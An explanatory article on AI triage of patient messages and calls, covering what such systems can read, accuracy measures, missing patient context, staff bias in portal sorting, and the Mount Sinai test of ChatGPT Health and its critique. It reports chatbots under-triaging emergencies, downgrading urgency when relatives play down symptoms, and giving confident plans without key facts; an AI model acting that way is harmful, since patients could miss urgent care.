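# AI triage that sees the request but not the patient's condition

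## What does an AI triage system do, and what can it see?

Triage means deciding in what order, and how soon, patients get attention when staff cannot see everyone at once. Hospitals, clinics and chatbot companies now use software for part of this work. The software takes in a message, a phone call or bedside readings, estimates how urgent the case is, and assigns a label or a rank. Some systems, called triage agents, also act on the ranking by moving a message up a queue, replying to the patient or paging a clinician.

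Suppose a patient writes to her clinic one evening through its website: "Hi, bit of a sore throat and a temp of 100.6 since this afternoon. OK to just take Tylenol and rest?" How urgent this is depends on facts her message leaves out. For most adults this is a cold, and the reply can wait until the next day. If she had chemotherapy ten days ago, it is an emergency, because chemotherapy can wipe out the white blood cells that fight infection, and a mild fever may be the only outward sign of an infection that could kill her. If she had a flu shot that morning, the fever is probably a passing reaction to the vaccine.

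Her note is a portal message, which a patient sends to a care team through the health system's website or app. It is also a request, the broader term for whatever reaches the triage system first, whether a message, a call, a chatbot question or a complaint stated at a desk. The chemotherapy is part of the patient context, the facts about the patient that the request might leave out, such as diagnoses, medicines, recent operations, usual vital signs and current treatment. The casual tone and the number 100.6 on its own are surface signals, features that are easy to read but only weakly related to medical need.

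### Triage before software

*AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) traces the modern rule of triage to Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s who treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. Today, a hospital ward nurse does a version of this whenever two call bells ring at once.

An operator and a nurse usually share the work of telephone triage. At one Cleveland Clinic health center, an operator checks the caller's symptoms against a list of key words. The operator sends calls about chest pain, shortness of breath or loss of vision straight to a hotline, and schedules a nurse to call back about other symptoms. The center set this up after finding that some patients who needed attention sooner were waiting in the call-back queue. A nurse can also ask questions, which matching symptoms to a list doesn't allow. Moran, in *Leveraging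 Nurse Triage Roles to Improve Care Access, Timeliness and Effectiveness*, describes registered nurses at Rush, a Chicago health system, who take calls for six primary care clinics, assess the symptoms, judge how serious they are and arrange the right level of care.

Emergency departments have the most formal triage method. Most American ones use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that hospitals began adopting in the late 1990s. Similar scales are named after Manchester, Canada and Korea. A nurse assigns the level based on the complaint, the vital signs, a clinical look at the patient and, in some scales, an estimate of how many tests and treatments the patient will need. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* that nurses using these scales do not always agree with one another, and that the scales do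 worst when serious illness is not apparent at the first assessment.

Any judgment of the software should take into account how often people get triage wrong. Basu reports a 2023 audit in which Kaiser Permanente researchers compared the assigned level with what the patient turned out to need, across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments. The level was wrong in 32.2% of visits. Patients were rated as more urgent than their condition warranted (over-triage) in 28.9% of visits and as less urgent (under-triage) in 3.3%, or about 176,000 people. Patients recently in intensive care were 37% more likely to be under-triaged, and patients on high-risk medicines were 30% more likely. A chart would normally hold both facts, so people at a triage desk also miss context, even with the patient in front of them.

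### Why health systems want to automate it

The main pressure to use AI triage comes from the volume of patient messages. Researchers at NYU Langone Health analyzed about 8 billion contacts between patients and care teams from January 2020 to December 2025, logged in software from Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records. Patients sent 1.34 billion portal messages in that time, and the rate rose by 153%. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports an increase from 0.99 to 2.50 messages a year per active patient. Among patients who sent any messages, the rate rose from 2.2 to 5.4.

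Those messages mostly did not replace visits or calls, which would have let clinics reassign staff to answer them. Over the same period, office visits rose 17% and telephone calls fell only 6%. Earlier research that AJMC cites found administrative content in more than 30% of patient messages, but someone still has to open each message to learn whether it is about a prior authorization or chest pain.

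### What today's systems can read

To judge how accurate these products are, it is more useful to sort them by their inputs than by what they do for staff, which is how vendors tend to describe them.

The Southern California Permanente Medical Group, part of Kaiser Permanente, has used its Smart Messaging Tool since March 2023. The tool analyzes only the text of a portal message, sorts it by topic, and moves messages that seem serious to the top of the queue. According to the Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top*, the time before a clinician read a high-acuity message fell from 22 hours to 5, and the tool classified 81% of messages correctly, compared with 44% for the older system. The older system relied on patients to state their own urgency, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, so it was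 a weak baseline. Kaiser also opened a central hub of clinicians to work through the sorted messages, which may account for some of the 17 hours saved.

Kaiser Permanente Northern California added a similar system to its record software in May 2022. The Kaiser Permanente Division of Research says that programmers trained the system on about 20,000 messages labeled by nurses and physicians, and that some labels send a message to a doctor faster. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* reports that the program resolved more than 1.5 million messages, nearly a third of the total.

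In a 2023 pilot at Stanford Medicine, one language model sorted incoming messages into four categories by subject (general, results, medications and paperwork). None of the categories indicated urgency. A second model drafted a reply, and a clinician chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. According to *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, the drafting prompt contained the message, fields such as age, department and allergies, and the last clinic note. That note is only a small part of a patient's record. If our patient last saw a dermatologist, it might not mention the chemotherapy.

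**Vital signs.** An early-warning score is a number calculated from a hospital patient's vital signs, and sometimes other data. It is meant to show when the patient is getting worse. The best-known one in Britain, the National Early Warning Score, dates from 2012 and was last substantially revised in 2017. It adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Nurses are expected to call for help when the total is high, and where the charts are electronic, the software can page for help automatically.

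Some AI triage systems can draw on the full patient record, including notes. At the Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina, software reviews a new patient's chart and works out which provider the patient should see and within what time. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, built it to spare schedulers the manual chart review. *Novant Health Partners with K Health to Launch AI-Enabled 24/7 Virtual Primary* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Novant Health, a hospital system in the Carolinas, launched round-the-clock virtual primary care in July 2026 with a chatbot, PatientGPT, inside the workflows of MyChart, Epic's patient portal. Working inside the record software makes it possible for a product to read the chart, but the vendor would have to confirm how much of the chart it uses. Many sepsis alerts, which warn automatically that a patient may have or soon develop a life-threatening reaction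 to infection, also draw on laboratory results and orders from the record. Another important measure for these alerts is lead time, which is how long the warning came before the event or before clinicians noticed it.

What an AI triage system can read does not determine what it is allowed to do on its own, as two tools at Duke show. In the endocrinology division, a language model reads each portal message and labels it with a category before the nurse opens it. As of February 2026 it did nothing more, and DIHI was still working with Epic on automatic routing for simple matters only, such as scheduling and forms. The nurses report that turnaround fell from about three days to one, though the formal evaluation was still under way. At the cancer institute, an AI voice agent now answers the nurse triage line. In a pilot it cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds,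 and Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that all eight of the institute's locations will get it. The pilot figure measures the drop in calls going directly to nurses, but not how many of the diverted callers needed a nurse immediately. On a cancer line, a caller with a mild fever may well need one.

### How to measure whether it works

Take an invented clinic that receives 1,000 messages, of which 2%, or 20, are truly urgent. Its triage system has a sensitivity of 80%, sensitivity being the share of truly urgent patients whom the system flags. It therefore flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4, who are under-triaged. Its specificity, the share of patients without an urgent problem whom it leaves unflagged, is 90%. That sounds good, but there are 980 such patients, and 10% of them is 98. The staff get 114 flags, 16 true and 98 false. The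 positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who truly have the condition, here 16 out of 114, or 14%. Written out, with prevalence as the share of all messages that are urgent:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The PPV is low mainly because few messages in the queue are urgent. If 20% were urgent, the same system would have a PPV of 67%. In the original queue, reaching even 50% at the same sensitivity would require a specificity of 98.4%. Having six out of seven flags wrong also leads to alarm fatigue, in which staff who have met many false alarms respond more slowly or weakly to new ones.

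Plain accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, hides the problem. The invented system classifies 898 of 1,000 messages correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would get 980 right. This is a reason to be careful with figures like Kaiser's 81%. Kaiser's team seems to have recognized the problem, because they set the tool to tolerate more false positives on high-acuity labels and accepted lower scores on the usual metrics.

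Real messages can be harder than the invented ones. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a range of triage tools on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged each message without seeing the software's output, and found a clinical hazard in 8.2%. The share in a whole inbox would probably be lower, because the researchers had first removed messages that were purely about appointments, billing or refills. Two setups met the researchers' target for use with clinician review. One caught 85.5% of the hazards but raised 729 alerts per 1,000 messages. A little under 10% of those alerts were for real hazards (the PPV), compared with 8.2% if messages were picked at random. The other caught 93.9% but raised 878 alerts per 1,000, so clinicians would still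 have to read nearly the whole inbox. No tool or combination reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity, the level the researchers had set in advance for triage without a physician.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more urgent patients but also flags more non-urgent ones. For a single measure that does not depend on the threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often called AUC). It is the chance that the system scores a random urgent patient above a random non-urgent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

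In an October 2026 review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Ashour and colleagues found 27 eligible studies of digital triage in emergency departments, but only four were similar enough to pool. All four tested models that predict which adults will deteriorate or need critical care. The pooled AUROC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The prediction interval, 0.803 to 0.922, is more relevant to a new hospital because it estimates the range in which the AUROC might fall in a new setting. In each of the four studies, the model's AUROC was higher than that of conventional triage, by 0.065 to 0.120.

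That is a real advantage in ranking. The review warns, though, that a high AUROC does not establish that a system does better at the threshold a hospital actually uses, or that patients fare better. The invented clinic shows why. Assume a system with an AUROC of 0.874, and assume that its scores for urgent and non-urgent messages follow two bell curves of equal width. The clinic can then choose among these:

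| Sensitivity chosen | Specificity that results | True flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 10 | 52 | 16% |
| 80% | 78% | 16 | 214 | 7% |
| 95% | 49% | 19 | 500 | 4% |

All three rows have the same AUROC, 0.874, but in one the system misses half the urgent patients, and in another it flags more than half the inbox. If a paper reports only the AUROC, a clinic can't tell which of the three it is buying.

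Ashour and colleagues tried to make the same translation for emergency departments, using the few studies that reported results at a stated threshold. Their scenarios gave 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases per 10,000 visits and 45 to 120 more false escalations. If the low ends of those ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, that is three or four extra false alarms for each additional critical case caught, which many emergency physicians would probably accept. But these are projections from assumed prevalences and thresholds, and the underlying studies are weak. The reviewers rated only one of 14 prediction-model studies at low risk of bias. A second 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, covered 14 studies with AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.991 and found no prospective or randomized trials among them.

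## Why can't a more capable model make up for missing facts about the patient?

A more capable model will misread fewer messages, but some triage errors would remain even if it read every message perfectly, because messages can leave out facts that affect the patient's risk. Suppose two patients each write to their clinic, "My calf has been sore since yesterday," and one of them had a knee replaced three weeks ago. Surgery raises the risk of a blood clot in the leg, and a clot can break loose and lodge in the lungs. A system that reads only the messages gets the same input for both patients, so it has no basis for judging one more urgent than the other, regardless of the model's size or how much medicine is in its training data.

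The best score anyone can work out from the words alone is an average. If r stands for the request and c for a possible patient context, then

P(urgent | r) = Σ P(urgent | r, c) × P(c | r), summed over every context c

The left side is the probability that a patient who sends this request needs urgent care. It is the average of the probabilities of urgency in each context (recent surgery, no recent surgery), weighted by how common each context is among people who send the request. These weights differ from those for the whole population, because people who have just had a knee operation are more likely to write in about a sore calf. A more capable model can estimate the left side more accurately. But the request contains no further information that could separate the two patients, so even a correct estimate is too low for the patient with the recent knee replacement and too high for the patient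 without one.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people report a sore calf in the same words. Fifty had surgery in the last month, and 20% of them, or 10, have a clot. Of the other 950, 1%, or 9.5, have a clot. The probability of a clot given the words is therefore 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.95%.

The clinic has 50 same-day slots. Ranking on the words alone amounts to picking 50 people at random, which finds about 1 of the roughly 20 clots. A system that also has data on who had surgery gives the slots to the 50 surgical patients and finds 10 clots. The rest are among the other 950 people, and finding them would require other facts, such as an earlier clot or active cancer.

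Knowing about the surgery increases the number of clots found tenfold, but it lowers the mean squared error, a common measure of average error, by only 9%, from 0.0191 to 0.0174. The mean squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a clot, 0 for none).

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for the same limit in 3,617 real emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine inputs, including blood pressure and hemoglobin. A model given only those inputs can't distinguish between two patients who have the same values for all nine. The researchers sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups with identical inputs. They found that within these groups, on average, doctors' decisions to admit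 or discharge still tracked who later needed urgent treatment, died or came back. The doctors seem to have known something that was missing from the inputs, which is plausible because they could examine the patients. Most of the groups held only a handful of people, so the evidence is only suggestive.

When Alur and colleagues added the doctors' decisions to a prediction for the remaining 724 patients, the mean squared error fell from 0.144 to 0.136, too little to rule out chance. The calf example shows that a small drop in average error can still matter a lot for who gets seen first. But the doctors did not use their extra information especially well. They admitted 86% of patients when about 42% turned out to need it, and a simple cut-off on the score was more accurate overall than their decisions.

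Some researchers now include the patient's context in their tests of message triage. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) had models choose the more urgent of two messages. In two of their three collections, each message comes with data from the patient's record, such as medicines and diagnoses, because these affect the triage decision.

### Can the system get the facts from the patient?

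Patients often state the context themselves. Suppose 60% of the surgical patients in the calf example mention their operation. The system gives those 30 people slots, fills the other 20 slots at random, and finds about 6 clots instead of 1, without access to the record. But the 20 surgical patients who don't mention their operation are worse off. Since most people with a recent operation mention it, the estimated risk for a message that doesn't mention one drops from 1.95% to 1.4%, while these patients' real risk is still 20%. If 90% mentioned the operation, the system would find 9 clots and rate the remaining surgical patients even lower, at 1.1%.

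People leave things out because they forget or don't know what matters. A participant in *Exploring Medical Information Needs and Accessibility in Swedish Dental Care* described patients who say they take no medicines and turn out to take seven. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the tool assigns her to routine follow-up. Current chatbots still depend on what users tell them. In the health conversations in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model used the history that users supplied but did not recover some of what they had left out.

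A more capable model can also be better at inferring context from hints, and this does help. Suppose 60% of the surgical patients, but only 10% of the others, mention in passing that they have been stuck on the sofa lately. A weak model might ignore the remark, but a strong one would move the 125 people who made it to the front. About 7 of them have clots, so about 3 of the 50 slots would go to patients with clots, three times as many as before. However, the model still can't identify the 30 of the 125 who had surgery.

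In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) withheld about half of the symptoms of each of 1,034 synthetic patients and gave the rest to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models' first answer was in the right broad category 75% to 84% of the time, but it was the exact diagnosis only 0.6% to 11% of the time. Having the model rephrase the question first did not close the gap, since rephrasing adds no facts. Missing symptoms don't fully explain the low scores. The models also did badly with the information they had, since answering "viral sinusitis" every time would have scored 29%.

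Asking for the missing facts can help, because the answers give the system new input. When a separate program asked for the withheld symptoms, exact diagnoses in the same test rose to between 58% and 71%. But the simulated patients answered from a complete file, which real patients don't have. In *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice*, a study of history-taking by computer, some patients denied having had fainting episodes or diabetes that their charts recorded. In *Medical History of Elderly Patients in the Emergency Setting*, basic facts about 11.5% of the emergency patients over 75 were available only from the family doctor.

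The system also has to choose the right question. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers, where a program can calculate which hidden facts change the best plan. They scored each plan from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (unworkable). GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.03 when it had every fact at the start, and 0.60 when it had to ask for the hidden ones. Models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. These were not medical tasks, but the models could solve the problems when given all the facts and still failed to uncover many of the facts they needed.

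### How a missing fact can reverse a risk estimate

In the calf example, the missing fact blurs the difference between two groups. A missing fact can also make the more endangered group look safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia project in which this happened. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

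The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

Some invented figures show how the averaging formula produces this result, with treatment as the context. Suppose 95% of asthma patients get intensive care and 5% of them die, while 25% of those who stay at home die. The recorded death rate for asthma patients is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25%, or 6%, compared with about 11% among all patients in the real data. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because of that 6%, their risk of death would be 25%. The weights in the average came from past care, and acting on the model's advice would change them.

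More accurate models did not solve this. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients, because the networks had surely learned the same asthma pattern as the readable rules, and nobody could check what else they had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the patients, using 46 facts about each, none of which was the treatment given in hospital. It was the most accurate model they tried, but it also rated asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for the same reason. Its users could repair it by deleting the asthma term or resetting it by hand.

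An ordinary accuracy test won't catch the mistake, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Learning the pattern actually improves the model's score, as Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He considers the model good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under usual care, but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

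Adding the missing fact may not be enough. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that a model retrained with that fact would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk. But in *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) describe a New Zealand heart disease model that already includes treatment. It predicts an 11% risk over five years for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine. If only the medicine entry is changed, to show that she doesn't take it, the prediction falls to 8%. The medicine is very unlikely to be harming her. Doctors tend to prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, and the model has no record of that history. So a system may need data on why a patient is on a treatment, as well as whether she is on it.

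### When is a look-up worth making?

A patient's record can hold thousands of facts, and most of them have no bearing on a given request. Doctors face the same problem with tests. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a doctor should order a test only when the result could change what happens to the patient. For example, a man with typical angina, chest pain brought on by exertion, has a 90% probability of coronary artery disease. An exercise test would add little, because it would move that probability to 98% or 76% and most doctors would treat him either way. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) turned this reasoning into two cut-offs for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cut-off and treats at once above the upper one, so testing makes sense only between them.

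For a triage system, the rule is to look up a fact if

(chance that it changes the decision) × (harm avoided when it does) > cost of the look-up + harm from the delay

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for deciding when an AI agent should ask the user a question. The agent estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the value of its best action now and the burden of asking. It asks if the result is positive. In tests on tasks that included choosing among 15 diseases, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In some of the alternatives, the agent asked whenever its confidence fell below a set level. That rule ignores how much harm a mistake would do, and in triage a mistake may mean a missed appointment or a death.

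In the calf example, checking all 1,000 patients for recent surgery finds about 9 more clots than going by the words alone, or one for every 110 look-ups. If the software can query the chart in a second, finding each extra clot takes about two minutes. If an employee has to spend 15 minutes phoning another hospital for each look-up, it takes about 28 hours of work, while other patients wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) makes the related point that when agents on several tasks share one person, an agent that searches for information itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks.

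The rule leads to very different actions for different requests. Crushing chest pain is an emergency whatever the chart contains, so the system should escalate before reading it. A request to move an appointment can nearly always wait. The woman with the sore throat and mild fever falls between these cases. Few people who send a message like hers have had chemotherapy, but a day's delay could be fatal for those who have, so it is worth checking the chart every time.

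To apply the rule, the system has to estimate how likely a fact is to change its decision before seeing the fact, and an overconfident model will put that chance too low. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the researchers cut the history to 20% of the full information, the rate at which models recognized that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Models differ in this, however. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a three-month plan for postpartum depression although the researchers had withheld half of the user's message, while Claude Opus gave no confident answer of that kind in the same 50-item run. Instead of relying on the model's estimate, a hospital could link old messages to charts and outcomes, count how often a recent operation changed the urgency of a sore calf, and have the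 software check for a recent operation whenever the count justifies it.

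## What does a triager go by when it has only the patient's words?

People who sort portal messages often have little more than the message to go on. In most primary care practices at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system, messages go to a shared pool instead of the doctor's own inbox. A nurse or medical assistant reads each one and either answers it or forwards it to the clinician the patient wrote to. According to epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026), staff make this choice in seconds, with little clinical context. Triage software may come to copy these decisions, because a log of which messages staff forwarded is convenient training data.

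### How staff sort messages

Mitchell Tang of Columbia University and four co-authors studied the results of this sorting in *Care Team Response to Patient Portal Message Content and Writing Style* (*JAMA Network Open*, August 2026). They analyzed 3,619,390 message threads in which 511,020 adults asked for medical advice between 2021 and 2023, according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor*. Someone on the care team replied to 77.5% of the threads, but the clinician the patient had addressed replied to only 32.0%.

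Black patients were 3.7 percentage points less likely than white patients to get a reply from the clinician they wrote to, a relative difference of 11.6%. The gap was 1.1 points for a reply from anyone on the team. According to epocrates, these comparisons controlled for the patient's other illnesses and past use of care, the time the message was sent, and the clinician and practice. The pattern was similar for Hispanic patients, people who prefer a language other than English, people whose education ended with high school, and people on Medicaid. In *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages*, Tang, Mishuris and colleagues (2024) had already found that, among 39,043 patients, attending physicians replied less often, and nurses more often, to Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than to similar white patients.

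To look for an explanation, Mitchell Tang's team separated the content of each message from its style. In a random sample of about 990,000 English threads, software sorted the messages into 20 topics to capture content, and recorded their length, reading level, sentiment, punctuation, polite words and opening line to capture style. The team then used a statistical method called decomposition to divide each gap among these features. A feature accounts for part of a gap if it differs between two groups of patients and goes with fewer replies. Length is one such feature, because patients in the disadvantaged groups sent more short messages, and short messages reached the intended clinician less often.

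Style accounted for 48.0% of the gap between Black and white patients, and content for 5.7%, according to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026). If the gap in the sample was the same as in the full data, style accounted for about 1.8 of the 3.7 points and content for about 0.2. Style accounted for 60.5% of the gap between patients with a high school education and those with a college degree.

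The opening line mattered most. Clinicians answered 38.7% of messages that began with their last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. They answered 49.7% of messages longer than 200 words and 21.0% of those with 4 to 25 words. The woman with the sore throat and mild fever wrote 21 words and did not name her doctor, so if staff at her clinic sort messages the way these staff did, someone other than her doctor will probably answer.

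Physicians answered 26.8% of messages containing "please" and 33.8% of those without it. This comparison is unadjusted, and the difference may have little to do with politeness. People asking for a refill may be especially likely to write "please", and physicians answered only 19.6% of refill requests, which staff can usually handle.

The study measured who replied but has no data on harm to patients. A nurse's answer may be as good as the doctor's and may come sooner. The data come from a single health system and leave out replies by phone or in person. So the 3.7-point gap is not a rate of under-triage, although a patient whose message never reaches the doctor loses one chance for somebody to remember the chemotherapy.

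The researchers also separated content from style imperfectly. Their twenty topics are a coarse measure of content. A mild headache that has lasted a week and a sudden one with vomiting could fall under the same topic, so the difference in severity would not count as content. They counted length as style, but a longer message usually contains more clinical facts. Some of the 48.0% may therefore be medical information that staff were right to act on. The researchers answer that the pattern held across topics and groups of patients, which makes it less likely that style stands in for something else. That answer is more convincing for the greeting than for length, because greeting a doctor by name doesn't indicate how sick the patient is. It may, however, lead staff to think that the patient wants that particular doctor.

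A model trained to predict which messages staff forward would learn both the reasonable and the unreasonable habits, because both help it predict. Training on urgency labels from clinicians, as Kaiser Permanente Northern California did, avoids the worst of this, but those clinicians read the same greetings and short notes. Mitchell Tang's team warns that AI trained on the same data can repeat the bias, and suggests that AI could instead summarize a message's clinical content without its style.

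### The ChatGPT Health test

A chatbot that advises the public also works from the patient's words, and no nurse reviews its answer before the patient reads it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, on January 7, 2026. Less than seven weeks later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in *Nature Medicine*.

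Clinicians wrote 60 short case descriptions, and three physicians set the correct urgency of each. The researchers then submitted each case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to care such as lack of insurance, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses, each of which had to give one of four urgency levels: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now.

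ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It caught the classic ones, such as stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). But it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis (a buildup of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin) and for impending respiratory failure. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which the chatbot listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting. The chatbot also over-triaged nearly 65% of the non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting a doctor's visit to people who could have stayed at home.

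When family or friends played down the symptoms, the recommendation in borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually toward less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of these recommendations would have changed without such comments, an odds ratio of 11.7 raises that to 38%, and the interval runs from 16% to 66%. The effect is probably large, but its size is uncertain.

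A triage nurse would give a remark like this some weight, because a husband who can see that his wife is talking and walking normally knows something the chatbot doesn't. But he can't see the acid level in her blood. The patient's race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect, though the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out effects that would matter to patients.

The tool's crisis banner, which gives the 988 suicide hotline number, was also a poor guide to risk. It appeared more often when patients with suicidal thoughts described no specific method than when they described one. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, called the alerts inverted relative to risk, since a specific plan signals more immediate danger.

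### Did the test format cause the misses?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports the company's argument that the chatbot is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test allowed one message and one answer. The Mount Sinai researchers addressed this objection in their paper, arguing that a tool that misses half of emergencies when given clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages real people write.

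The most detailed critique comes from Australia. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) went through the released data and found that the 52% comes from four vignettes, the only ones with the emergency room as their single correct answer. Two describe the same asthma attack, with and without measurements, and two describe the same case of ketoacidosis, with and without laboratory results. Each vignette had 16 versions, giving 64 responses, and 33 of these rated the urgency too low. The 64 don't include the strokes and allergic reactions that the chatbot caught, so the 52% doesn't measure how often it would miss emergencies in general.

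Of the 33 misses, 28 were among the 32 asthma responses and 5 were among the 32 ketoacidosis responses. Doctors also disagree about the asthma case, in which the patient can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency room was the only defensible advice, but Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send that patient there.

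Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran all 60 vignettes through six models current in spring 2026: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the facts the same but varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. A second physician compared the patient-style versions with the originals and had eight of them replaced. Two AI judges converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale.

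| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The overall scores barely change, but the highest under-triage rate for the four emergencies is three times the lowest. Every free-text answer that counted as a miss was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours", the next level down. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, but the scale has no same-day level, so the judges had to round down. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis, that the patient should check glucose and ketones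 at once and be seen that day, and that high readings meant going to the emergency room. That advice is reasonable, and it identifies the missing information. When the same models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency room every time.

Letters are not always the better format. In an earlier experiment with a differently written asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 to 6 of 25 runs when they had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when they could write freely. The two Claude models got it right in both formats. So the answer format can cause misses or prevent them, depending on the case and the model. The experiments also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it, because the model gave a new answer in each format.

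The critique seriously weakens the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages safely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues never tested the product because it was not available in Australia, and its answers to the asthma case are on record. When they tried the Mount Sinai prompts on two other models, a reassuring remark from a relative or friend also affected one of them. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient to the emergency room in all 8 versions without the remark, but in only 1 of 8 with it. GPT-5.2 did so in all 16. Susceptibility to such remarks therefore varies by model, and a hospital would need to test for it in the one it buys.

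### Would a conversation have fixed it?

The rerun also allowed only one message, so it doesn't resolve OpenAI's main objection, which is the lack of dialogue. In the rerun, 60% of the free-text answers made going to the emergency room depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment in this field.

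In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested part of the dialogue defense. They rebuilt 500 cases from medical conversations and consultations so the facts come out in stages, and labeled the right next step at each stage: ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a routine visit, or send the patient to urgent care. They ran 11 models on 269 of these stages. When the right step was to ask, only 33.5% of the answers did so, even with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The models often recommended care before they had the facts to choose it.

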